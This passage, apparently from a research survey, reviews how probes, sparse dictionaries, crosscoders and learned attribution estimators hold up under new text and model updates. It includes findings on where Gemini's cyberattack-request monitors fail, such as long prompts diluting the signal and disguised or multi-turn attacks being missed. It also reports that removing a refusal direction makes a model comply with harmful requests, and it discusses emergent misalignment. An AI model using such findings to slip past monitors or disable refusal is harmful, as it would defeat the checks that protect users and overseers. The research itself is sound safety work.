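Some design decisions make little difference on familiar data but a large difference on other data. On a smaller version of the suite, averaged over both models, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 on familiar data and a last-layer probe scored 0.52, but on a different task they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging activations over the whole response gave 0.58 on familiar data and using only the last token gave 0.57, but on a different task they gave 0.25 and 0.09. A developer who compared these two methods on held-out training data would have almost no reason to prefer averaging.

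The advantage of middle layers held in five of six models. The exception was a small Qwen model, where later layers worked better. More complex probe networks did not consistently do better than simpler ones. On a different task, linear probes' scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.05 depending on how the probes were fitted.

The results also depend on the measure of quality. When Stacey and colleagues graded the outputs with a language model judge instead of AlignScore, the Llama probe's short-answer score after training on one dataset of a different task rose from 0.32 to 0.45. On long outputs, its score after training on many other datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14. Probes that were also trained on the judge's grades did better still.

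One member of the team compared 50 pairs of outputs per dataset by hand to check the grades. AlignScore's agreement with these judgements, where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for two sets of short answers but only 0.32 for one set of news summaries. Poor labels, rather than the activations, may therefore explain some of the collapse on long outputs, but the sample is too small to estimate how much.

#### Backing off to the baseline

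Stacey and colleagues used these results to design a method that relies on the probe near its training data and on the model's own probability elsewhere. For each new output, they measure how far its activation lies from the training activations, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. They then rank this distance among those of the training examples and scale the rank from 0 to 1 to get R. The model's probability gets a weight of R + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, and the probe gets the rest. For an output at the 20th percentile of distance, the model's probability therefore gets 70% of the weight and the probe gets 30%. The probe gets no weight for outputs at or beyond the median.

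On familiar short answers, the combination scores 0.66 for Llama, higher than either the probe or the baseline alone. Under the three strongest shifts, it scores exactly the same as the baseline on both models, so in effect it no longer uses the probe. That is better than relying on a failed probe, but it only works where the baseline is good. On long outputs, the combination scores 0.20 for Llama even without a shift, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. It also converts scores to ranks within a batch, so in its present form it cannot score single answers as they arrive.

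### Gemini probes on short and very long prompts

In preparation for probes that Google now runs on live traffic, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognize cyberattack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes differ mainly in how they combine the tokens of a prompt. If x_j is the activation at token j of a prompt with n tokens, the main designs are:

- **Averaged linear probe.** The score is (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j.
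- **Moving-average probe.** It uses the same kind of weights w, but computes E_j = 0.5(w·x_j) + 0.5E_(j−1) along the prompt and takes the highest E_j as the score.
- **Attention probe.** A small network turns each x_j into y_j. Each of several heads, with learned vectors q and v, then contributes Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j). This is an average of v·y_j that gives more weight to tokens with a high q·y_j.
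- **MultiMax probe.** Each head contributes the single highest value of v·y_j.
- **Rolling-window probe.** It computes the attention average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result.

The training data contain short attacks, ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and multi-turn conversations. They contain no long prompts, no jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards) and no attacks from automated red teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests as stories. The validation set, used to set the threshold, contains only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The test set includes all of these kinds of prompt.

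Kramár and colleagues made the long test prompts by adding the contents of code repositories to a short request. The ordinary long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Classifier | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
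| Moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

An attention probe that misses a tenth of short attacks misses seven-eighths of long ones. It raises no false alarms on ordinary long prompts, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would not notice the missed attacks.

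#### How length hides the signal

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 50 tokens of a prompt are harmful, and q·y_j is 5 higher for each of them than for any harmless token, which gives each about 148 times the weight of a harmless token. The harmful tokens carry 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 500 tokens but 0.8% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, even if their activations are the same in both.

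The two linear probes suggest that averaging over a long prompt diluted a signal that was still present at individual tokens. Both probes come from the same training procedure, and both raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary short prompts. The probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of long attacks, while the one that uses the highest moving average missed 1.73%.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would do so 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Real positions are not independent, but the measured rates show the same tendency, with the moving-average probe flagging 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and a MultiMax probe with twenty heads flagging 82.14%.

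The rolling window's weights add up to 1 within each ten-token window, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute them. The score is an average over the window, so a single odd token counts for less than it would under a plain maximum. With this method, a probe trained without long prompts had a miss rate of 3.03% and a false alarm rate of 1.23%.

Training on long prompts works slightly better on both counts, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and have to be moved in and out. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, to search for new designs. The best one it found was trained only on short prompts and misses 4.76% of long attacks. Across all tests combined, the differences between this design and the rolling-window probe are not statistically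 significant.

The new designs do not handle every kind of shift. The rolling-window probe still misses 42.46% of the disguised attacks from automated red teaming. It also misses 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such attacks, so unfamiliar text is not the only source of error.

A summary figure also does not show how badly a probe can fail on one type of input. The weighted test error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, is 3.53% for the attention probe and 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, yet one of them misses 29 times as many long attacks as the other.

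#### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a prompt is harmful gives good results on long text, but running a language model on every prompt takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe and the language model in a *cascade* with two thresholds. A prompt passes if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold and triggers the safeguard if the score is at or above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to the language model.

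A cascade that sends about 8% of prompts to Flash has a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if the probe's score falls between the thresholds. If a long prompt dilutes the signal, its score may fall below the lower threshold, as a harmless prompt's would, and the prompt is then not passed to the language model. A cascade therefore needs a probe that works on long text.

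### Frozen probes that kept working

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports one of the clearest positive results. Each prompt contains a list of entities paired with obligations, a block of distracting text, and a question about which obligation belongs to one of the entities. A linear probe predicts the correct obligation from the activation at the end of the prompt. The probe is sometimes right when the model's answer is wrong, so a disagreement between them suggests an error. The error detector's score is the probe's confidence, with a positive sign if the probe and the model agree and a negative sign if they disagree.

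On familiar prompts, this score detects errors better than the model's own confidence does, by an average of 0.12 AUROC across six models. Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probe and changed either the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of interference. The score still led by an average of 0.10, and it led on every model under each change. When they made two changes at once, the score stayed ahead on five of the six models. On the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, it trailed the model's confidence by 0.08 under one pair of changes and by 0.15 under another.

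Each prompt pairs entities and obligations at random, so the probe cannot infer an obligation from an entity's name. But the task is artificial, with one-token answers, and the figures are leads over a baseline, which would stay the same if both detectors got worse by the same amount. Most of the probe's lead also appears to come from the comparison with the model's answer. On familiar prompts, across sixteen models, the probe's confidence without that comparison was no better than the model's own confidence.

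Results on computer code are more mixed. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write programs and then judge them with a yes or no. They trained probes to predict either whether the program passes its tests or whether the model's verdict on it is right. They tested the probes on shifts between programming languages (Python, C++ and Java) and between two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). The table gives the AUROC for one of the models, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

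| Target and shift | Probe trained on the test distribution | Transferred probe | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program correct, puzzles to practical tasks | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Program correct, practical tasks to puzzles | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| Program correct, new language | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| Verdict correct, puzzles to practical tasks | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| Verdict correct, practical tasks to puzzles | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
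| Verdict correct, new language | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |

Campos and colleagues conclude that predictors of program correctness transfer between benchmarks, but predictors of verdict correctness do not. The transferred probe for program correctness is well above chance, but it barely beats the model's confidence in one direction of transfer and falls far behind it in the other. The probe beats the model's confidence on both targets only when the shift is a change of language, and even then its lead on program correctness is not statistically significant.

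Much of the surviving signal also concerns the problem more than the program. If a model always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest, a probe that only recognized the hard problems would have a perfect AUROC over all programs without detecting mistakes in any of them. To separate the two abilities, Campos and colleagues also compare correct and incorrect programs for the same problem. After a change of language, the AUROC for program correctness on these pairs is only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs. Such a probe may help decide which problems need extra testing, but it is unreliable for choosing among several solutions to the same problem.

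They also tried restricting the probe to the part of the activation that controls the verdict. To find it, they copied parts of the activation from one program's run into another's and searched for six directions that, when copied, also transferred the first program's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on these six directions predicted verdict correctness with an AUROC of 0.728 after a change of language, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the full activation. Probes on random sets of six directions reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small size of the probe does not explain the gain. The method had no such advantage on the other model, gpt-oss-20b, and neither model's verdict probes transferred reliably between benchmarks.

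### Why the tests disagree

The disagreement arises partly because researchers compare probes with different baselines. Transferred probes often beat chance, but they beat the model's own output probabilities much less often. Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers on such probes published since 2024 and found that 46% left out a strong untrained baseline. More than half tested only one kind of shift, and no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. They also note that positive claims often rely on synthetic test data, as the binding result does.

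Training data that break up misleading correlations also seem to help. The opposite statements in Marks and Tegmark's data and the random pairings in the binding task both keep an easy substitute for the intended property from predicting the label. But Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still did badly after training on some negations, so a few contrasting examples may not be enough. For some properties, it is also hard to decide what the contrasting examples should be. A sentence about a city is easy to negate, but there is no equally simple way to produce a correct and an incorrect news summary that are otherwise alike.

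For a developer, the most useful distinction is whether the probe has diluted the signal or the signal's relation to the activations has changed. In the long Gemini prompts, individual tokens still carried the signal, so a new way of combining them recovered most of the lost performance without training on long prompts. In ProbeDrift, a new linear probe trained on each dataset can still do well, but the best choices of layer and averaging recovered only part of the loss on short answers and almost none on long ones. A developer can begin to tell the cases apart by checking, on a small labelled sample of the new text, whether the frozen probe's scores at individual tokens still separate the classes. If they do, a different way of combining the tokens may be enough. If they don't, but a new probe trained on the new text succeeds, the developer will probably need labelled training data from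 the new domain.

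## Experiments on sparse dictionaries with new text and new model versions

Researchers don't choose a sparse dictionary's latents in advance, so a concept that rarely appears in the dictionary's training text may have no latent, even if the model represents the concept well.

### Why a rare concept gets no latent

For one activation x with reconstruction x̂ and latents h, a standard training loss is

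L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j h_j.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the total latent activity, with every decoder direction held at length 1. Training minimises the average of L over all tokens in the training text.

Suppose a concept appears in a share p of the tokens. Each time, it adds a component of length a to the activation, in a direction that no other latent covers. Without a latent of its own, each appearance costs a² in reconstruction error. With a latent at value h, the cost is (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = a − λ/2. If a is greater than λ/2, the latent then saves (a − λ/2)² per appearance, and its average saving per token is

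p(a − λ/2)².

The number of latents is fixed, so concepts compete for them by how much they save per token. With λ = 1, a faint feature with a = 1 that appears in 1% of tokens saves 0.0025 per token. The name of a rare disease, with a = 3 and one appearance in a million tokens, saves 0.00000625, or 400 times less. In a medical corpus where the name appears once in a thousand tokens, it saves 0.00625, more than the faint feature, even though the model is the same.

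Many newer dictionaries control the number of active latents directly. TopK dictionaries keep the k largest entries of h and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU dictionaries set every entry below a learned threshold to zero. These methods change the saving per appearance, but it is still multiplied by p.

Large dictionaries have such gaps too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a case from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary with 34 million latents. When new text contains a concept that has no latent, the part of the activation that represents it either stays in the reconstruction error or spreads over latents for other concepts. In the second case, the descriptions of those latents will be misleading.

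### New text

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these dictionaries with Gemma Scope, a public set that Google DeepMind trained on general text. At similar numbers of active latents, the medical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the Gemma Scope latents that responded to the medical text included one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an". A linear map from the activations could also predict more of Gemma Scope's reconstruction error than of the medical dictionaries' error, which suggests that Gemma Scope misses concepts that have directions in the model.

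This comparison tested the medical dictionaries on medical text, the kind they were trained on. It does not measure how well they would do on contracts or code, where the training objective implies they would also have gaps.

Some gaps in what dictionaries capture matter for safety. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that dictionaries trained on pretraining text (the mostly web-based text a model first learns language from) lack latents for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chat data have them.

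The training text may also affect whether a second training run finds the same latents. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's in the other dictionary. For Pythia 2.8B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, 29% of latents were shared when the dictionaries were trained on text generated by the model itself, and 13% when they were trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions.

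Unfamiliar text therefore seems to make dictionaries less reproducible, but training on a model's own output has no general advantage. In five other models, dictionaries trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, shared slightly more latents than those trained on the model's own output. Even so, only 11% of latents were shared for Llama 3.1 8B. Retraining a dictionary from scratch thus produces mostly new latents, which need new descriptions.

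#### Finding the right latent

Even if a dictionary has a suitable latent, researchers may choose the wrong one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered. They searched a dictionary of about 131,000 latents using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and built a separate classifier from each of the best latents. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%.

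They then tried four other datasets. At layer 31, both the probe and several latents did well on equations, where an unanswerable item contains an unknown variable. A few latents also did well on questions about celebrities' ages, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on yes/no questions. Neither method was reliably better on new text.

At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well on the yes/no question, equation and celebrity datasets but that the search on SQuAD had not picked. They conclude that the standard search can fail even when good latents exist. However, among 131,000 latents, a few are likely to separate the classes in almost any dataset, so finding a different good latent for each dataset does not show that the dictionary has a latent for answerability in general. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets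 the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the search by giving a classifier all the latents, each recorded only as on or off for the whole text. They trained it to detect toxic comments in English and tested it on comments in Spanish, Russian and German. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 15% to 20% lower than that of classifiers trained in the target language. Translating the comments into English first did not close the gap.

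In both experiments, the researchers kept the dictionary fixed and trained a probe, in this case a small classifier, on its latents using one kind of text. Such a probe can pick up the same misleading correlations as probes trained directly on activations.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations and human feedback. Training a new dictionary for every fine-tuned version would take a lot of compute, so in 2024 researchers tested whether the base model's dictionary still works after fine-tuning. They trained dictionaries on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and applied each dictionary to both models. All the text came from the Pile, so only the model changed.

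| Dictionary | Model it reads | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

On the chat model, the base dictionary looks almost as good as the chat dictionary by loss recovered, but clearly worse by explained variance.

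Much of this disagreement comes from scale. The chat model's loss is 1.70 with its original activations, 10.37 when zeros replace them, 1.80 with the base dictionary's reconstructions and 1.78 with the chat dictionary's. The difference of 0.02 between the dictionaries is small compared with the range of 8.67, and zeroing a whole layer is an unrealistically harsh baseline. The two measures are closer when we compare what each dictionary misses. The base dictionary fails to recover 1.15% of the loss, about a sixth more than the chat dictionary's 0.99%. It leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, about a quarter more than the chat dictionary's 30.8%. The rest of the disagreement may arise because explained variance counts errors in every direction, while the loss depends only on directions that later layers use to predict the next token.

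#### Outlier tokens

The table leaves out activations with extremely large norms, which make up about 0.2% of the total in the chat model. Nearly all of them occur at line breaks or at the special token that marks the start of a text. The base dictionary reconstructs them so badly that including them raises its average squared error on the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350 and cuts its explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%, although it still recovers 98.38% of the loss. In a small Qwen model, including them lowers explained variance from 59.2% to −160.2%.

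An average that includes the outliers can therefore make a dictionary look useless even though it works on more than 99% of tokens. But excluding the outliers hides a real failure at a few positions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the model there.

#### Fine-tunes that break the dictionary

The first version of Gemma 2B was an exception. Its base dictionary recovered only 25% of the chat model's loss, even without the outliers, while the chat dictionary recovered 99%. The base and chat versions of this model have unusually different weights, which probably explains the failure.

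A follow-up experiment applied dictionaries trained on base models to two narrower fine-tunes, a Mistral-7B for mathematics and a Gemma 2B for Python code. The Gemma fine-tune started from the chat version, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base model.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
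| Explained variance, before → after | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Increase in loss from reconstructions, before → after | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |

In Gemma, the damage also appeared in the latents. In the base model, 48% of them were never active in a sample of 256,000 tokens, compared with 0.1% in the Python version. The cosine similarity between old and new activations might give an early hint of such a failure, but two models are too few to set a threshold.

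#### Separating the text from the model

People use chat models for conversations rather than passages from the Pile, so text and model usually change together. In the Mistral study, the chat dictionary's explained variance fell from 69.2% to 54.4% when it was tested on the chat model's own answers to instructions, a drop of about 15 percentage points. Using the base model's dictionary on the same answers lowered explained variance by only about 5 points more, to 49.7%.

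*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of new text and a new model version separately for six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text increased the base dictionaries' unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed little change at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's base training data. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with a quarter as much training data. For ordinary chat tuning, the text a dictionary was trained on appears to matter more than the model version.

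#### Fine-tuning the dictionary

The Mistral researchers continued training the base dictionary on the chat model's activations, using 5 million tokens of the Pile, compared with 800 million tokens to train a dictionary from scratch. With the outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the chat dictionary's 69.4%. The same method worked on the Qwen model with 2.5 million tokens.

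This means reconstruction can be repaired with little compute, but the researchers did not check whether the latents were as interpretable as those of a new dictionary. Further training can also change what a latent responds to, so the old descriptions would need rechecking, which may take more work than the training.

### Pruned models

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. *Magnitude pruning* removes the smallest weights. *Wanda* also considers the size of the inputs each weight receives, so a small weight with large inputs may survive. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied Google's public dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model.

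The table also gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss. A model that guessed evenly among 1,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 1,000.

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Unexplained variance | Active latents per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Magnitude, 30% removed | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
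| Magnitude, 50% removed | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable after Wanda removes up to half of the weights. The dictionaries do still reconstruct activations well, but a model with a perplexity of 34,020 can hardly predict text. Two of the pruned models have the same unexplained variance, 0.024, even though their perplexities differ by a factor of 100. Low reconstruction error therefore does not even show that the model still works. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B did worse, with unexplained variance rising from 0.267 to 0.373 under Wanda and to 0.533 under magnitude pruning at 50%.

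Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for latents that matched those of the original model. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the least frequently active fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequently active fifth. They suggest that pruning destroys general features and spares specialised ones.

The training procedure could produce the same pattern. The comparisons use a single random seed, and fewer than 4% of the latents matched between two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds. A rarely active latent gets few updates during training, so it may stay near a starting point that both dictionaries share. Comparing original and pruned models across different seeds would help settle this.

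### Whether a latent keeps its meaning

After a model update, one can run the passages used to describe a latent through both models and check whether it activates on the same tokens. In the follow-up on narrower fine-tunes, the average correlation between a latent's old and new activity was 0.96 for the Mistral mathematics model and 0.39 for the Gemma Python model. About a tenth of the Gemma latents still had correlations above 0.8, so some descriptions may remain accurate even when reconstruction has become very poor. But these correlations were measured on the dictionary's original training text, not on the mathematics and code that people would use the new models for.

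Galichin and colleagues ran web text through the base and chat models and examined the tokens on which the two differed most, those whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The squared error of the dictionary's reconstructions of the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the error from substituting the base activations. The dictionary therefore still captured much of what was specific to the chat model, but many of the active latents were different. Of the 100 latents active for each activation, between 18 and 67 were the same in both models (a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 to 0.5).

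They call this *feature drift*, meaning that the old latents still describe the model but are active in different contexts. The overlap figure may exaggerate the drift, since a latent that barely makes the top 100 counts as much as the strongest one. Their evidence from refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more persuasive.

#### Refusal built from old latents

In the chat model, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions gives a direction that controls refusal. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from the latents of a dictionary trained on the base model's activations on web text. They chose the latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They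 then fitted a weighted sum of these latents' decoder directions to the refusal direction.

| Test with 64 latents | Chosen in the chat model | Chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe answers to harmful requests after removal (originally 1.0) | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Share of harmless requests refused after addition | about 0.5 | below 0.05 |

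Only 5 of the 64 latents were on both lists. The dictionary contained latents that help produce refusal in the chat model, but most of them were not among the latents that responded most to harmful instructions in the base model. A description written from base-model passages could easily miss this new role.

The result also helps explain the earlier finding that dictionaries trained on pretraining text have no refusal latents. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, so a search for one refusal latent would fail, even though a combination of 64 latents can control refusal.

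Some of the apparent drift may arise because the two sets of activations came from different kinds of token. The chat activations came from the last token of the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's message from the reply. The base model has no such template, so its activations came from an ordinary line break.

#### A base dictionary on GPT-4o

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, GPT-4o, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a dictionary with 2.1 million latents on its base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied the dictionary unchanged to the finished chat model and to copies fine-tuned on bad advice in areas such as health or car repair. These copies had begun to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

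Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after this fine-tuning, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each latent's direction to the model's activations. The latent with the strongest effect is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This experiment gives better evidence of the latent's role than the pretraining passages alone, because it tests the latent in the models of interest.

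The rise in this latent's activity perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the advice and code datasets. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the latent's activity rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, while the behavioural test still found no misalignment. But the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of those models also scored as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think that many of the answers scored as misaligned were close to incoherent rather than malicious. They also note that brief fine-tuning leaves most representations similar, and that longer training might require a different tool, such as a crosscoder.

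*SAE as a Crystal Ball*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), relies more directly on the assumption that latents keep their meaning. After they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 817 mathematics problems, 100 latents accounted for a quarter of the total change in activity. Zeroing the most changed latents quickly reduced the model's mathematics accuracy, while zeroing random ones did not. This fits the assumption, but random latents are a weak comparison because most latents are inactive on any given text, so zeroing them would usually have little effect.

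### Crosscoders and concepts that fine-tuning creates

A dictionary trained on the base model has no latents for concepts that appear only after fine-tuning. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on both models at once. It takes the two models' activations on the same token and computes one list of latents f. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model:

x̂_base = Σ_j f_j d_j(base) + b_base,  x̂_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j(chat) + b_chat.

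A latent whose base direction is near zero in length helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. Early users of crosscoders interpreted these "chat-only" latents as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that a concept shared by the base and chat models can look chat-only. This can happen because the original crosscoder loss penalizes each active latent in proportion to f_j(‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖).

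- **Complete shrinkage.** The calculation for a single dictionary applies to each model here. If a concept's component in the base model is shorter than λ/2, the cheapest base direction is zero. With λ = 1, a concept with a component of length 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model would look chat-only.
- **Latent decoupling.** One shared latent costs f(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖). Two separate latents that are active on the same tokens, one for each model, cost f‖d(base)‖ + f‖d(chat)‖, which is the same. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer the shared latent, and one concept can appear as a base-only latent and a chat-only latent.

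A variant called BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents but doesn't penalize their size. It therefore doesn't directly push short directions toward zero, and if two latents are active for the same concept, both count toward the limit.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, one with the original loss and one with BatchTopK. To test whether a chat-only latent was specific to the chat model, they measured how much of its chat direction was present in the base model's reconstruction and reconstruction error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the original loss were not specific to the chat model, while most of those from BatchTopK were.

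They then added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the output with the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific and split them in half. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half reduced the gap between the two models by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. The chat-only latents included one for requests for harmful instructions, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own feelings.

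About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on chat-template tokens. Web text doesn't normally contain these tokens, so p is close to zero for any concept that appears only on them, and training on web text doesn't reward a dictionary for learning a latent for that concept. The training text for a chat model's dictionary should therefore include conversations in the model's own format.

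Even with all of its latents, the crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. Minder and colleagues say that it cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat tuning from an old one that is now active in new contexts. For example, the base model might have a direction for threats in fiction, which the chat model also uses for harmful requests. On those requests, only the chat model's activations would contain that direction, so the crosscoder could assign it a chat-only latent even though the base model already had it.

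A frozen base dictionary has the opposite bias, because it can describe changes only in terms of old latents. In the refusal experiment, 64 of those latents were enough to remove most refusals, so reuse explains much of the behaviour. But together they have a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so they account for only about a quarter of its squared length. The rest may come from other old latents or from something the base model never represented, and neither tool can yet distinguish between these possibilities.

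## Experiments on learned attribution estimators and surrogate explainers

Researchers can test an attribution estimator without human labels by comparing its output with that of the slow method it replaces. They often do this, but nearly always on inputs from the same source as its training data and on the model it was trained to explain.

### Shapley values for two features

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a set S are visible. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

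φ_i = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|),

where the sum covers every set S without feature i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as S. The formula averages what the feature adds over all sets of each size, then over the sizes.

For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (3, 4), with hidden features set to zero, v is 0 with no features, 6 with x₁ alone, 4 with x₂ alone and 10 with both. Feature x₁ adds 6 and x₂ adds 4 in either order, so their Shapley values are 6 and 4.

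### FastSHAP's training objective

FastSHAP avoids this sum by using a second definition of the same values, as the solution to a least-squares problem. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw an input x from the training data, a class y and a set S of features.
2. Compute v(S) − v(∅), the joint contribution of the features in S.
3. Add up the estimator's current scores for those features.
4. Adjust the estimator's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two numbers.

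The loss is the average of this squared difference:

L(θ) = E_x E_y E_S [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i(x, y; θ)]².

An input's scores must also sum to the model's output minus v(∅). In the earlier loan example, the pair of scores that sums to 0.8 and is closest to the separate contributions (0.4, 0.2) is (0.5, 0.3), the Shapley values.

Jethani and colleagues prove that a flexible enough estimator with perfect training returns exact Shapley values almost everywhere in the data distribution. The proof does not cover other inputs, because the loss is an average over training inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. Estimators that return (2x₁, x₂) and (x₁ + x₂, x₁) then both have zero loss, and both give scores with the right sum on every input. On the new input (1, 5), the correct scores are 2 and 5, but the second estimator returns 6 and 1.

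FastSHAP's default surrogate adds another dependence on the training data, since it learns to fill in hidden features from what usually accompanies the visible ones. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and average zero, either feature alone is enough to predict f, so each gets a score of 1.5 at the input (1, 1). In a population where the features are independent, the correct scores for the same input and model are 2 and 1. A frozen surrogate would keep the old relation between the features, so comparing the estimator with Shapley values computed from that surrogate would not reveal the error.

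### After a model update

If the developer retrains the model and f becomes x₁ + 2x₂, FastSHAP's estimator still gives each input the same scores, because it receives only the input and the class.

| Scores for the input (3, 4) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the old model | 6 | 4 | 10 |
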